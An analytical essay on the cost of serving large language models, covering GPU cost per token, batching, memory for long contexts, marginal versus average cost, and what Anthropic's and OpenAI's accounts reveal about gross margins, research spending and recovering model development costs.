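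The full model at first failed this test because it predicted that nobody could serve Llama 3 70B as fast as the leading host did at that price, even with 8-bit weights. Adding speculative decoding removed the conflict. The paper infers that the host was using that or something similar, but notes that the host may instead have had faster software for exchanging data between chips. The paper also set its assumption about how much customers value speed so that its results would match the market. The comparison therefore supports the general size of the estimates better than it supports any one figure.

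Prices are only a rough guide to costs, so they are limited evidence about profit. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* found that hosts' list prices differ substantially even for the same open-weight model.

### Long contexts and long reasoning

Batching lets users share each read of the weights, but the GPU must still read each user's cache separately, so batching does little for customers with long documents. If customers of the 32-billion-weight model average 20,000 stored tokens each instead of 2,000, the H100 has room for eight users instead of 80. It still reads 72 GB at each step but produces only a tenth as many tokens, so the cost per million tokens rises from $0.40 to $3.96.

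Larger models have the same problem. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, caches 360 kilobytes per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, each user's cache takes up 36 GB, and once the batch has more than seven users, reading the caches takes longer than reading the weights. At $2 a chip-hour, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, whatever the batch size, according to the Epoch AI paper.

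Developers have therefore redesigned models to store less. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2, because it keeps keys and values in a compressed form. This requires more arithmetic, which can again become the limit on speed, even with contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

The cost of each token rises linearly with the number of tokens before it. With 32 users in the batch, each user's share of the weights is 1 GB per token. After 10,000 tokens the cache adds 2.5 GB, so the next token costs about three and a half times as much as one with no context. MBI Deep Dives' *The Fat-Tailed Economics of AI* therefore overstates the effect of length when it says the 10,000th word of an answer needs "exponentially more computing power" than the first.

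Even so, the cost of a whole answer rises faster than its length. If the customer's question needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning and reply instead of 1,000, the server stores an average of 6,500 tokens for it instead of 2,000. If every customer asks such questions, the chip can serve only 24 at once, and the cost per million tokens rises to $1.30. The answer then costs 1.3 cents, which is 33 times as much for ten times the length.

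For shorter answers, cost rises roughly in proportion to length. Zhuang and colleagues gave the same 2,993 requests to a reasoning model, also with 32 billion weights. It wrote about 1,150 tokens per request, ten times as many as the ordinary model. With 16 requests at a time, using the reasoning model instead of the ordinary one raised the cost nearly tenfold, from $0.36 to $3.47, and the score on the medical test from 65.5 to 69.6.

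Token prices have fallen quickly, but customers have used more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped remarkably fast, and it cites an estimate that token prices fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year at equal performance. But much of the improvement in the best scores has come from using more costly models. Epoch AI's analysis of models from the major providers found that halving the error rate typically makes a model two to six times slower. AT&T's use rose from about 8 billion tokens a day to 27 billion after it introduced systems of several cooperating agents, according to the FinOps Foundation, an industry group for managing cloud spending. If the cost per token had halved over the same period, AT&T would still have spent about 70 per cent more on tokens.

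### Idle chips and new chips

So far, every figure has included the full rent of the chip, but the rent stays the same when a chip with spare capacity serves another user. If the H100 goes from 32 users to 33, each step takes 0.2 milliseconds longer, which slows the other users' answers by about 1 per cent. A host that rents its chips pays nothing more to serve the extra user, so this slight delay is the only drawback.

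An operator that owns its chips also pays for electricity. Zhuang and colleagues estimate that one A800 costs 78 cents an hour, of which 64 cents is depreciation, 8 cents electricity and 6 cents maintenance. The operator has already bought the chip, so running it for an otherwise idle hour costs at most the 8 cents for electricity, about a tenth of the total. This low short-run marginal cost helps explain why cloud companies rent out spare chips at a steep discount if they can take them back at short notice. Sarı puts the median discount at 46 per cent for the group of chips that includes the H100.

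An operator whose business keeps growing eventually needs more chips, so the long-run marginal cost includes them. For the A800, it is the full 78 cents an hour plus a share of the server, network and staff costs, which the estimate leaves out. The estimate also assumes that the chip lasts three years and is never idle. If the chip lasted six years, depreciation would fall to 32 cents an hour and the total to 46 cents. Chip life is just as uncertain for large companies. Evans notes in *Ways to think about token pricing* that the widely reported gross margins on inference already deduct server depreciation, but that outsiders don't know whether the companies assume five years or seven.

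A price between the two marginal costs earns some money from idle chips but, like the airlines' low fares, does not cover the cost of replacing equipment.

### When every chip is full

Once the H100 is serving its maximum of 80 users, the operator can add a customer only by turning another away. Serving the new customer then costs the operator the revenue it would have earned from the other one. If tokens sell for $1 per million, the operator loses $1 in sales for every million tokens it generates for the new customer, even though the chip time costs only 40 cents and the electricity far less. An operator with free users can turn one of them away instead and lose no revenue.

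A user with 20,000 stored tokens takes up as much memory as ten users with 2,000 each, but receives tokens no faster than any one of them. When memory is full, serving that user means giving up ten tokens for every token produced, so the cost is $10 per million. A seller that charges everyone the same price per token therefore loses money on such users when it is busy, though not when it has memory to spare.

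The operator could rent a second H100 for $3.92 an hour, but one extra customer would bring in only about 28 cents an hour. At $1 per million tokens, the second chip covers its rent only once it has 19 users. Until then, the operator does better to turn customers away or let them wait, unless it expects enough of them to stay.

Sometimes operators can't rent more chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100 capacity as sold out from February to April 2026, while contract prices rose from $1.50–2.05 an hour in January to $2.10–2.70 in April. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs. An operator with chips had to weigh each customer against the others it could have served. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the weeks before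 the end of November. For an operator with unsold servers, one more token again costs little more than the electricity.

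## What company accounts show about the two costs

Outsiders can estimate what a token costs to generate, but they rarely know how large a developer's models are or how heavily it uses its chips. Company accounts can be used to check these estimates because they record what the developer spent.

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document that describes a company's finances to investors before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) describes it as the first largely audited view of a leading AI company's finances. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the audit does not cover the 2026 results. Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the prospectus on 2 November.

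### Anthropic's first half of 2026

In the first six months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The computing figure covers research and training as well as serving. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of revenue, the accounting line for the direct cost of serving customers, at $2.4 billion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after that cost:

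(16.286 − 2.4) ÷ 16.286 ≈ 85%

Anthropic therefore spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. This is close to the example of the imaginary developer, which charged $5 per million tokens and spent $1 to serve them, a gross margin of 80 per cent.

Dividing the cost of revenue by the whole computing bill gives the share of computing that served customers:

2.4 ÷ 8.945 ≈ 27%

This assumes that the cost of revenue consists entirely of computing. The true share is lower if that cost also includes customer support or payment fees, and higher if Anthropic records the computing for free users elsewhere. On that assumption, for each dollar Anthropic spent on computing for customers, it spent another $2.70 on computing for other purposes, mainly research. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that serving costs are comparable to training costs, because Epoch AI compares the cost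 of serving a model over its whole life with the cost of training that model, whereas Anthropic's bill also includes experiments and work on models it has not yet released.

Anthropic's revenue rose by 1,300 per cent from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while its cost of revenue rose by only 135 per cent. These growth rates imply that in the first half of 2025 it had revenue of $1.16 billion and spent about $1.02 billion on serving, a gross margin of about 12 per cent. A year later, its revenue was $15.1 billion higher and its serving cost only $1.4 billion higher, or 9 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

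Higher volume cannot explain this by itself, because the cost of serving should rise with the number of tokens. If the price and cost per token had stayed the same, cost of revenue would have risen to about $14 billion. Anthropic must have spent less per token, earned more per token, or moved some costs to another line of the accounts. Lower spending per token is likely, since newer chips, better software and larger batches all reduce it. Anthropic may also have been paying in early 2025 for chips that its customers were not yet fully using. The 9 cents suggests that marginal cost was low compared with the price, but it doesn't measure marginal cost, because the totals don't separate these causes.

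Kahn writes that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, but this exceeds the $8.9 billion total for all its computing. The smaller figure appears to be sound. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives computing expenses of $18.808 billion for the first nine months and $9.863 billion for the third quarter, which leaves $8.945 billion for the first half. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) also uses a total of $8.9 billion, and reports that most of it went on research and less than a third on serving customers.

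If serving took $2.4 billion, research and other uses took about $6.5 billion. The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's total research and development expense, which would include researchers' pay. That would leave about $3.2 billion for pay and other research costs. This amount is plausible, since the company's entire staff cost $1.857 billion in the second quarter alone (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

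### When demand outran contracted capacity

Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and lost money again in the third. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research but not interest or changes in the value of investments.

| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
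| Computing and infrastructure | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.86 |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| All operating costs | 6.40 | 10.58 | 17.52 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |

*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports $2.08 of revenue per dollar of computing in the second quarter, so dividing that quarter's revenue by 2.08 gives its computing cost. Subtracting second-quarter costs from the half-year totals gives the first quarter's costs.

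Anthropic's spending on computing rose by 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue from the first quarter to the second, and by 80 cents from the second to the third. It bought about half of the third quarter's computing, $5.0 billion, under short-term commitments, and said this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It attributed the operating loss of $567 million mainly to that spending and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

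Anthropic's explanation gives no figure for how much more the short-term capacity cost, but the accounts allow a rough estimate. If computing had stayed at 48 per cent of revenue, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less on it. If the higher price of short-term capacity caused that whole difference, Anthropic paid about 50 per cent more than the $3.3 billion the same capacity would have cost under long contracts.

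The real premium may be lower, because other changes also raised computing's share of revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adjusting for this lowers the estimate to about 40 per cent, and it would be lower still if research computing also increased. For comparison, contract prices for H100 chips rose by about a third during the shortage between January and April.

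Such a premium raises marginal cost above average cost. Suppose a developer has a multi-year contract for 100 servers at $20 an hour each. Demand grows until it needs 140, so it rents another 40 at short notice for $30 an hour each. The 140 servers cost $3,200 an hour, or about $23 each on average, but each additional server costs $30. A developer that used the average cost in its accounts to decide whether to accept more work would underestimate the cost of that work during a shortage.

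Even with the premium for expensive chips, Anthropic's marginal cost was probably well below its price. Serving cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half, and a 50 per cent premium would raise that to 22 cents. Renting the expensive chips was therefore better than turning customers away. The premium hurt Anthropic's results because it applied to half of all computing, most of which does not serve customers. Which chips Anthropic assigned to which task makes little difference, because if the cheaper chips are used to serve customers, research has to use the expensive ones.

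A developer could instead take chips away from research for a few months, but would risk falling behind with its next model. According to Dina, Anthropic expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open. If it does, its long-run marginal cost will be lower than the third quarter suggests.

### OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI did not publish its audited accounts for 2025, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, so it spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Research and development made up more than half of the costs.

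All costs other than research therefore came to less than $17 billion. That limit is above OpenAI's revenue, so these totals don't show whether OpenAI would have made money in 2025 if it had stopped doing research.

The way OpenAI buys computing also makes it harder to separate the cost of serving from the cost of research. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, received about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its total spending. When one supplier provides chips for both purposes, the buyer has to decide how to divide the bill. It can do so reasonably by measuring the hours that chips spend on each task, but outsiders see only the resulting split.

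Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026 were only $1.04 per dollar of revenue. Much of the difference from OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from comparing different years. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic's computing alone cost $4.381 billion, or $1.72 for each dollar of its $2.545 billion revenue. More recent accounts for OpenAI would make a fairer comparison. OpenAI filed for its own share sale in June 2026, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026), but its 2025 accounts remain the fullest public record of its costs.

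MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller than Anthropic. Z.ai's total costs in the first half of 2025 were about a fiftieth of Anthropic's a year later. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of their accounts, MiniMax and Z.ai both spent much less on serving customers than on research.

Research was also the largest cost at the two American companies. If the $9.7 billion is Anthropic's total research expense, it made up 57 per cent of the company's operating costs in the first half of 2026, similar to OpenAI's share. The four companies differ greatly in revenue and number of users, but serving is not yet the main expense at any of them.

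### What gross margin leaves out

Companies differ in what they count as cost of revenue. A developer can raise its gross margin by recording a cost under research or marketing instead. This doesn't change its operating profit, which is calculated after those costs too.

A developer can count the computing used by free users as a cost of revenue, or as a marketing expense on the grounds that some of them will later pay. Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion and spends $4 billion on serving, half of it on free users. Its gross margin is 60 per cent if cost of revenue includes free users and 80 per cent if it doesn't. The choice matters most for a company like OpenAI, which does a large share of its serving for free users.

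The effect is probably smaller at Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses that pay by usage. Each $1 billion of serving cost recorded outside cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised its gross margin by about six percentage points. Even if Anthropic had counted all its computing costs as cost of revenue, including those for research, its gross margin would still have been about 45 per cent.

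A developer's reported revenue and costs also depend on how it records resellers' commissions. It can count the customer's whole payment as revenue and record the reseller's share as a marketing expense or a cost of revenue, or it can count only the part of the payment that it keeps. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each of them.

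Suppose a customer pays $100 through a marketplace, the cloud company keeps $20, and Anthropic spends $15 on computing. Anthropic has $65 left however it records the sale, but its gross margin depends on the method.

| Treatment of the $20 commission | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing expense | $100 | $15 | 85% |
| Deduction from revenue | $80 | $15 | 81% |
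| Cost of revenue | $100 | $35 | 65% |

The 20 per cent commission is only an illustration. If it applied to 40 per cent of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, the commissions would have come to $1.3 billion. If Anthropic recorded them as a marketing expense, moving them to cost of revenue would have reduced its gross margin from 85 to 77 per cent. Deducting them from revenue would have left the margin almost unchanged, at 84 per cent, but lowered its reported revenue by 8 per cent. Comparing two developers' revenues can therefore mislead if they account for marketplace sales differently.

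Idle capacity is harder to trace. A developer needs enough chips for the busiest hours of the day, and can use the spare ones for research at night and reasonably charge those hours to research. A host without a research department has to charge all the rent to serving. The earlier server costs $30 an hour and, when half busy, sells 10 million tokens an hour. At $5 per million tokens, its hourly revenue is $50, so the host's gross margin is 40 per cent. A developer that uses the other half of the server for research can charge half the rent to research and report a gross margin of 70 per cent on the same sales.

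The developer gets something for the second $15 if the research was worth doing. But if it would not otherwise have rented those chips, its research budget is covering the cost of being ready for peak demand. Part of a large developer's apparent advantage over a small host may come from this difference in accounting, although sharing chips between research and serving also saves money.

Before the prospectus appeared, outsiders had to estimate Anthropic's gross margin from what they knew about its computing. PitchBook put it at about 44 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. That would mean a cost of revenue of about $6.5 billion, which is more than Anthropic's entire computing bill for the quarter, $5.6 billion, and far more than the $2.4 billion cost of revenue it reported for the half-year. The estimate is much closer to the 52 per cent of second-quarter revenue left after all computing,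 including research, than to the margin implied by the reported cost of revenue. Sacra warns against confusing the two measures, because computing bills cover more than serving and so can't be used alone to calculate a gross margin.

### Whether high margins flatter the business

The sceptics' main complaint is that gross margin is a poor guide to the finances of a business that must keep developing new models. If a developer has to keep doing research to stay in the market, the margin on its existing models is only the money available to pay for the next ones. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had a gross margin of 85 per cent, similar to a software company's. This left $13.9 billion after serving costs, which was less than its other operating costs of about $14.6 billion.

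*This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, from Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, made an earlier version of this argument without relying on gross margin. It compared Anthropic's payments to Amazon with estimates of its revenue and concluded that the Amazon bill was already consuming that revenue before any payments to Google. The later accounts support this conclusion for 2025, when computing cost far more than Anthropic earned, but they don't support extending it to 2026.

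In September 2026, after the press had reported parts of the prospectus, *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) dismissed reports that Anthropic was profitable. Gruber objected that the reports relied on accounting methods Anthropic would not define, and expected that the company would not put such claims in writing. A month later, the public prospectus showed an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter.

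Anthropic's operating results answer the sceptics better than its gross margin, which Palazzolo emphasises in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Lorica points out that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. These figures include the computing for training new models, so moving a computing cost from serving to research cannot change them. The improvement since 2023 is even larger. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing that year, according to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and Lorica gives its revenue as $41 million, or about 9 cents per dollar of computing.

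Revenue per dollar of computing fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, interrupting the trend. Anthropic made an operating loss, but without the $2.0 billion of donation charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue, about the same share as in the second quarter. Computing's share of revenue rose, but other costs, excluding the donation charges, offset the increase by falling from 43 to 33 per cent of revenue. Those other costs grew by only about 13 per cent while revenue grew by 47 per cent.

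Anthropic's preferred measure, adjusted operating margin, is higher because it leaves out share-based pay as well as the donations. It was 19 per cent in the second quarter and 15 per cent in the third. Share-based pay came to $1.1 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic would presumably have to pay its researchers more cash if it gave them no shares, so it makes sense to treat share-based pay as a real cost of development.

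Anthropic's cash flow also looks better than its operating profit, because cash flow does not deduct pay in shares and includes interest on money raised from investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and cites a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half, and Sacra gives $6.6 billion for the first nine months. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, notes that interest brought in $1.1 billion in the first half, more than the operating loss of about $0.7 billion, and jokes that Anthropic is a bank with a money-losing AI business on the side. That is fair for the first half as a whole, but it overlooks the change from a loss of $1.67 billion in the first quarter to a profit in the second.

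Net loss is the least useful figure for this argument because it also counts items outside the running of the business. Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half, mostly because the company's rising value increased the accounting cost of its convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. That increase was unrelated to the cost of training or serving a model.

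Kedrosky's concern about prices is more serious. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so a fall in token prices quickly reduces it. If Anthropic had charged 20 per cent less throughout the first half of 2026 and sold the same number of tokens, its gross margin would have fallen only from 85 to 82 per cent, still excellent for a software company. But its operating loss would have grown from $0.7 billion to about $4 billion, if its other costs had stayed the same.

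Lower prices would also attract more use. To earn the same amount after serving costs, Anthropic would have needed to sell 31 per cent more tokens. That increase is modest for a company whose revenue more than doubled in one quarter, but growth slowed in the next. The extra tokens would also have cost more to serve if Anthropic had to rent short-term capacity for them. Many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must still pay for much of its computing under long-term contracts.

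## How development costs are spread over users and time

A developer has a limited time to earn back what it spent on a model, because customers can leave once a better one comes out. It recovers the money if

(price − cost per token) × tokens sold over the model's commercial life ≥ development cost

A model's commercial life runs from its release until most customers have moved to a better one. The weights work just as well afterwards, but few people will pay the original price to use them.

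### Users and months

Take the developer that spent $1 billion on a model, charges $5 per million tokens and spends $1 to serve them. If each user buys 2.5 million tokens a month, the developer earns $10 a month per user, after serving costs, towards the $1 billion. The table shows the total from all users.

| Users | Five-month life | Ten-month life | Twenty-month life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
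| 10 million | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 20 million | $1 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |

With 10 million users and a ten-month life, the developer just breaks even. Halving either leaves it with $500 million, half of what it needs. Cutting the price from $5 to $3 has the same effect, because the developer then keeps $2 per million tokens instead of $4.

Over several models, a developer loses more money from short model lives than from having few users. A developer that needs a new $1 billion model every ten months spends $1.2 billion a year on development. If each model lasts five months, it spends $2.4 billion. With 10 million users, it earns $1.2 billion a year after serving costs, so it loses $1.2 billion a year. With half as many users and models that last ten months, it would lose $600 million a year.

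An early end is also worse for a model that is still gaining users. Suppose the number of users grows steadily from zero to 20 million over ten months. The average is 10 million, so the developer breaks even, but the first five months bring in only $250 million. If a rival takes the customers at that point, the developer loses three quarters of the revenue it expected. If the developer's own next model replaces the old one, the developer keeps the customers, and their payments start to cover the cost of the new model.

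### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla and colleagues applied this test to GPT-5. OpenAI does not report revenue or costs for each model, so they counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, including GPT-5.1, older models such as GPT-4o, ChatGPT subscriptions and sales to programmers. The period ran from 7 August to 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which appears to have a different base model.

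OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. If it grew steadily between those figures, it averaged nearly $1.5 billion a month, or about $6 billion over GPT-5's period. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the cost of serving from a reported margin of 33 per cent for all of 2025, which implies that computing for paying and free users cost $8.8 billion in total. They assigned GPT-5's period the same share of this cost as of the year's revenue, or about $4 billion.

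| August to December 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Computing to serve paying and free users | 4 |
| Gross profit | 2 |
| Research and development in the four months before release | 5 |
| Shortfall | 3 |

The gross margin was about 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 25 to 45. The rest of the gross profit went on other running costs, including about $1 billion for staff who worked on existing products, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion for offices, lawyers and administration, so OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for any research. Sevilla and colleagues leave out the roughly 20 per cent of revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft, because it reflects how the two companies divide the proceeds and not what the models cost to run.

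The development cost is the hardest part to estimate. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025, but they counted as development cost only what it spent between the release of its earlier reasoning model o3 on 16 April and the release of GPT-5. Because spending was growing, they assigned 35 per cent of the year's total to those 16 weeks, which gives about $5 billion. The gross profit covered two fifths of that amount.

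Counting a different period could change the result in either direction. Work on o3 and its predecessor o1 contributed to GPT-5, so including it would raise the cost. But the $5 billion covers everything OpenAI's researchers did that spring, including work that helped only later models. GPT-5 would have paid for itself if at least three fifths of that spending was for other work.

Otherwise, GPT-5 would have needed ten months at the same rate of gross profit, or a gross margin of 83 per cent on the same revenue. Cutting off free users would not have been enough, because they used at most half of the computing. OpenAI's gross profit would have been no more than $4 billion, and fewer people would have gone on to subscribe.

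Sevilla and colleagues also tried adding GPT-5.2. By early March 2026 it had earned about $2 billion in gross profit, but its research had probably cost at least another $2 billion. This brings the totals to $4 billion in gross profit and more than $7 billion in research costs.

Later accounts change both sides of the calculation slightly. In the audited figures that Zitron (2026) reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, research was more than half of total spending, or at least $17 billion rather than $15 billion. At the same 35 per cent share, research in the four months before GPT-5 cost about $6 billion. OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 was 42 per cent, higher than Sevilla and colleagues assumed, according to 张 (2026) in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That would raise GPT-5's gross profit to $2.5 billion,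 still about two fifths of the research cost. The 42 per cent may be too high, since Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI records the computing for free users as a marketing expense.

The accounts cover the whole company, so they don't show how much of the research was for GPT-5 or how much of the revenue would have come in without it.

### Profitable models in a loss-making company

Dario Amodei argues that a developer can make money on every model and still lose money every year. He said this in an August 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, published as Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products, model economics*. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his example. A developer spends $100 million on a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion on a second model, which earns $2 billion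 in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third. Each of the first two models earns twice what it cost, but the company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

The losses grow because companies deduct research spending in the year they spend it. Each year's accounts therefore set one model's revenue against the cost of developing its successor, which is ten times as expensive to develop.

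These figures leave out the cost of serving. A model whose revenue is twice its development cost breaks even only if its gross margin is at least 50 per cent, and OpenAI's was below that in 2025. Amodei included serving costs when he repeated the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. In this version the model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, so it makes a $2 billion profit while the company spends $10 billion on the next one. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said, stressing that the numbers were only illustrative.

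The next table, in billions of dollars, extends his example to three generations of models at the same ratios. It assumes that each model normally sells for a year at an even rate. The last column is the gross profit from the model on sale minus the cost of developing its successor.

| Model | Development | Revenue | Serving | Profit on the model | Cost of the next model | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
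| First | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 | −7 |
| Third, if growth continues | 10 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 100 | −70 |
| Third, if growth stops | 10 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 | +20 |
| Third, if growth stops and a rival overtakes it after six months | 10 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Third, if growth stops and a rival overtakes it after three months | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 10 | −2.5 |

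Let r be a model's gross profit divided by its development cost, and g the cost of the next model divided by the cost of this one. A model is profitable if r is more than 1, but the company also has to pay for the next model, so it is profitable only if r is more than g. In Amodei's example r is 3 and g is 10, so the models make money but the company does not. If r stayed at 3, the company would become profitable once each new model cost less than three times as much as the last, even if development costs were still growing.

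For GPT-5, r was about 0.4. OpenAI's gross profit has remained below its research spending since then. In the first quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $5.7 billion and a cost of revenue of $3.5 billion, according to a report by The Information relayed in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). The gross profit of $2.2 billion was only about half of its average quarterly research spending in 2025, and a quarter of the $8.6 billion it spent on research in those three months. Revenue grew to about $10 billion in the third quarter, but the adjusted operating loss was larger, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

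Anthropic fits Amodei's description much better. Its gross profit in the second quarter of 2026 was at least $9.1 billion, more than its total operating costs of $6.4 billion in the first quarter. The models it was selling had therefore more than paid for the previous quarter's research, unless most of that profit came from much earlier research. So the argument holds for at least one developer in at least one period, but not for AI models in general, because it depends on the margin and on how long customers keep using each model.

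### What happens to margins if growth stops

In the most attractive row of the table, the third model earns $30 billion of gross profit and its successor costs only $10 billion. Amodei expects something like this eventually, since spending on computing can't keep tripling every year in an economy that grows far more slowly. But the row assumes that prices and serving costs stay the same, which critics doubt.

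Patel objected to Amodei that a developer's margin depends on how good the alternatives are, so the profits require progress that never ends. Similarly, thomaaaskirk argues in *Unit economics vs. the singularity* that if the leaders slow down, rivals will catch up, partly by distillation, and the price will fall towards the cost of serving, because customers can often switch models by changing one setting. On this view, the growth that causes the losses also keeps the margins high.

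Amodei answered that AI will have three or four large suppliers, as cloud computing does, because entering the market takes enormous capital and rare skills. He cited Cournot's model of competition, in which a small number of firms each choose how much to produce and the price adjusts. In its simplest form, with n identical firms,

gross margin = 1 ÷ (n × e)

where e is the percentage by which customers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1 per cent. With three firms and e equal to 1, the gross margin is 33 per cent. If e is 1.5, it is 22 per cent. Amodei is right that such a market does not push margins to zero. But they might still be too low to pay for research, and his own example needs them to be 75 per cent. He also argues that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which would allow higher margins than the formula gives. That matters more to his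 case than the small number of firms.

MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers* asks what would happen if a richer competitor, such as Google's parent, Alphabet, deliberately drove gross margins down to 30 per cent. The third model in the table costs $10 billion to serve. At a 30 per cent margin, the same tokens would bring in only $14.3 billion, and the $4.3 billion gross profit would not cover the $10 billion development cost. The developer would have to sell 2.3 times as many tokens to break even. A rival with other income can therefore harm the developer as much by cutting prices as by releasing a better model.

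### Research as a recurring cost

A developer pays for the research behind a particular model once, but to keep its customers it must keep paying for research on new models. In the example with a ten-month model life, development costs $100 million a month for as long as the developer stays in business, or $200 million a month if its models last only five months.

Patel suggested to Amodei that a developer that stopped research would profit for two months and then lose its margins, and Amodei agreed that demand for its models would disappear. Business customers would probably stay longer than two months, because they have to test a new model before they rely on it, but even a year of sales without research would only postpone the decline.

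A developer's research budget also depends on what its competitors spend. MBI Deep Dives points out that if performance depends on the amount of training, a competitor that spends $100 billion forces the others to spend a similar amount. OpenAI told investors that it would spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and $65 billion in 2027, about $44 billion more than it had previously planned.

Several things could lower the cost. Research for one model often helps the next, so a developer that has been at the frontier for years can build on its earlier work. Additional computing for training also brings diminishing returns. Amodei thinks a developer using half of its computing for research would gain little from raising the share to 70 per cent, because 1.4 times as much training makes only a slightly better model. It might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring engineers.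 A developer that specialises, as Anthropic has in programming, may keep its customers for longer even when a rival's model is better in general.

If every frontier developer slowed down together, their models would stay in use longer, but no single developer has much reason to slow down first. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would accept most limits on its pace only if they applied to the whole industry.

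AI may also do more of the research itself. Mowshowitz reads this as Anthropic's central business plan, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Automating research could make each advance cheaper. But if every leading developer does this at about the same time, models may improve faster and go out of date sooner, so total spending may not fall.

### Computing contracts as a second fixed cost

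A developer has to commit to computing capacity years before it knows how many customers it will have. It then owes the money whether or not it uses the chips, like a host that signs a long lease to get a lower rate. This commitment fixes the cost of serving and part of the research budget in advance.

Suppose the developer with 10 million users has monthly revenue of $125 million and spends $25 million of it on serving and $100 million on computing for research. If half of its users leave, revenue falls to $62.5 million. If it rents chips by the hour, it can cut serving to $12.5 million and research to $50 million, and still break even. If it has signed a contract for the full $125 million, it loses $62.5 million a month. It could try to sublet the chips, but demand for AI might well be weak everywhere by then.

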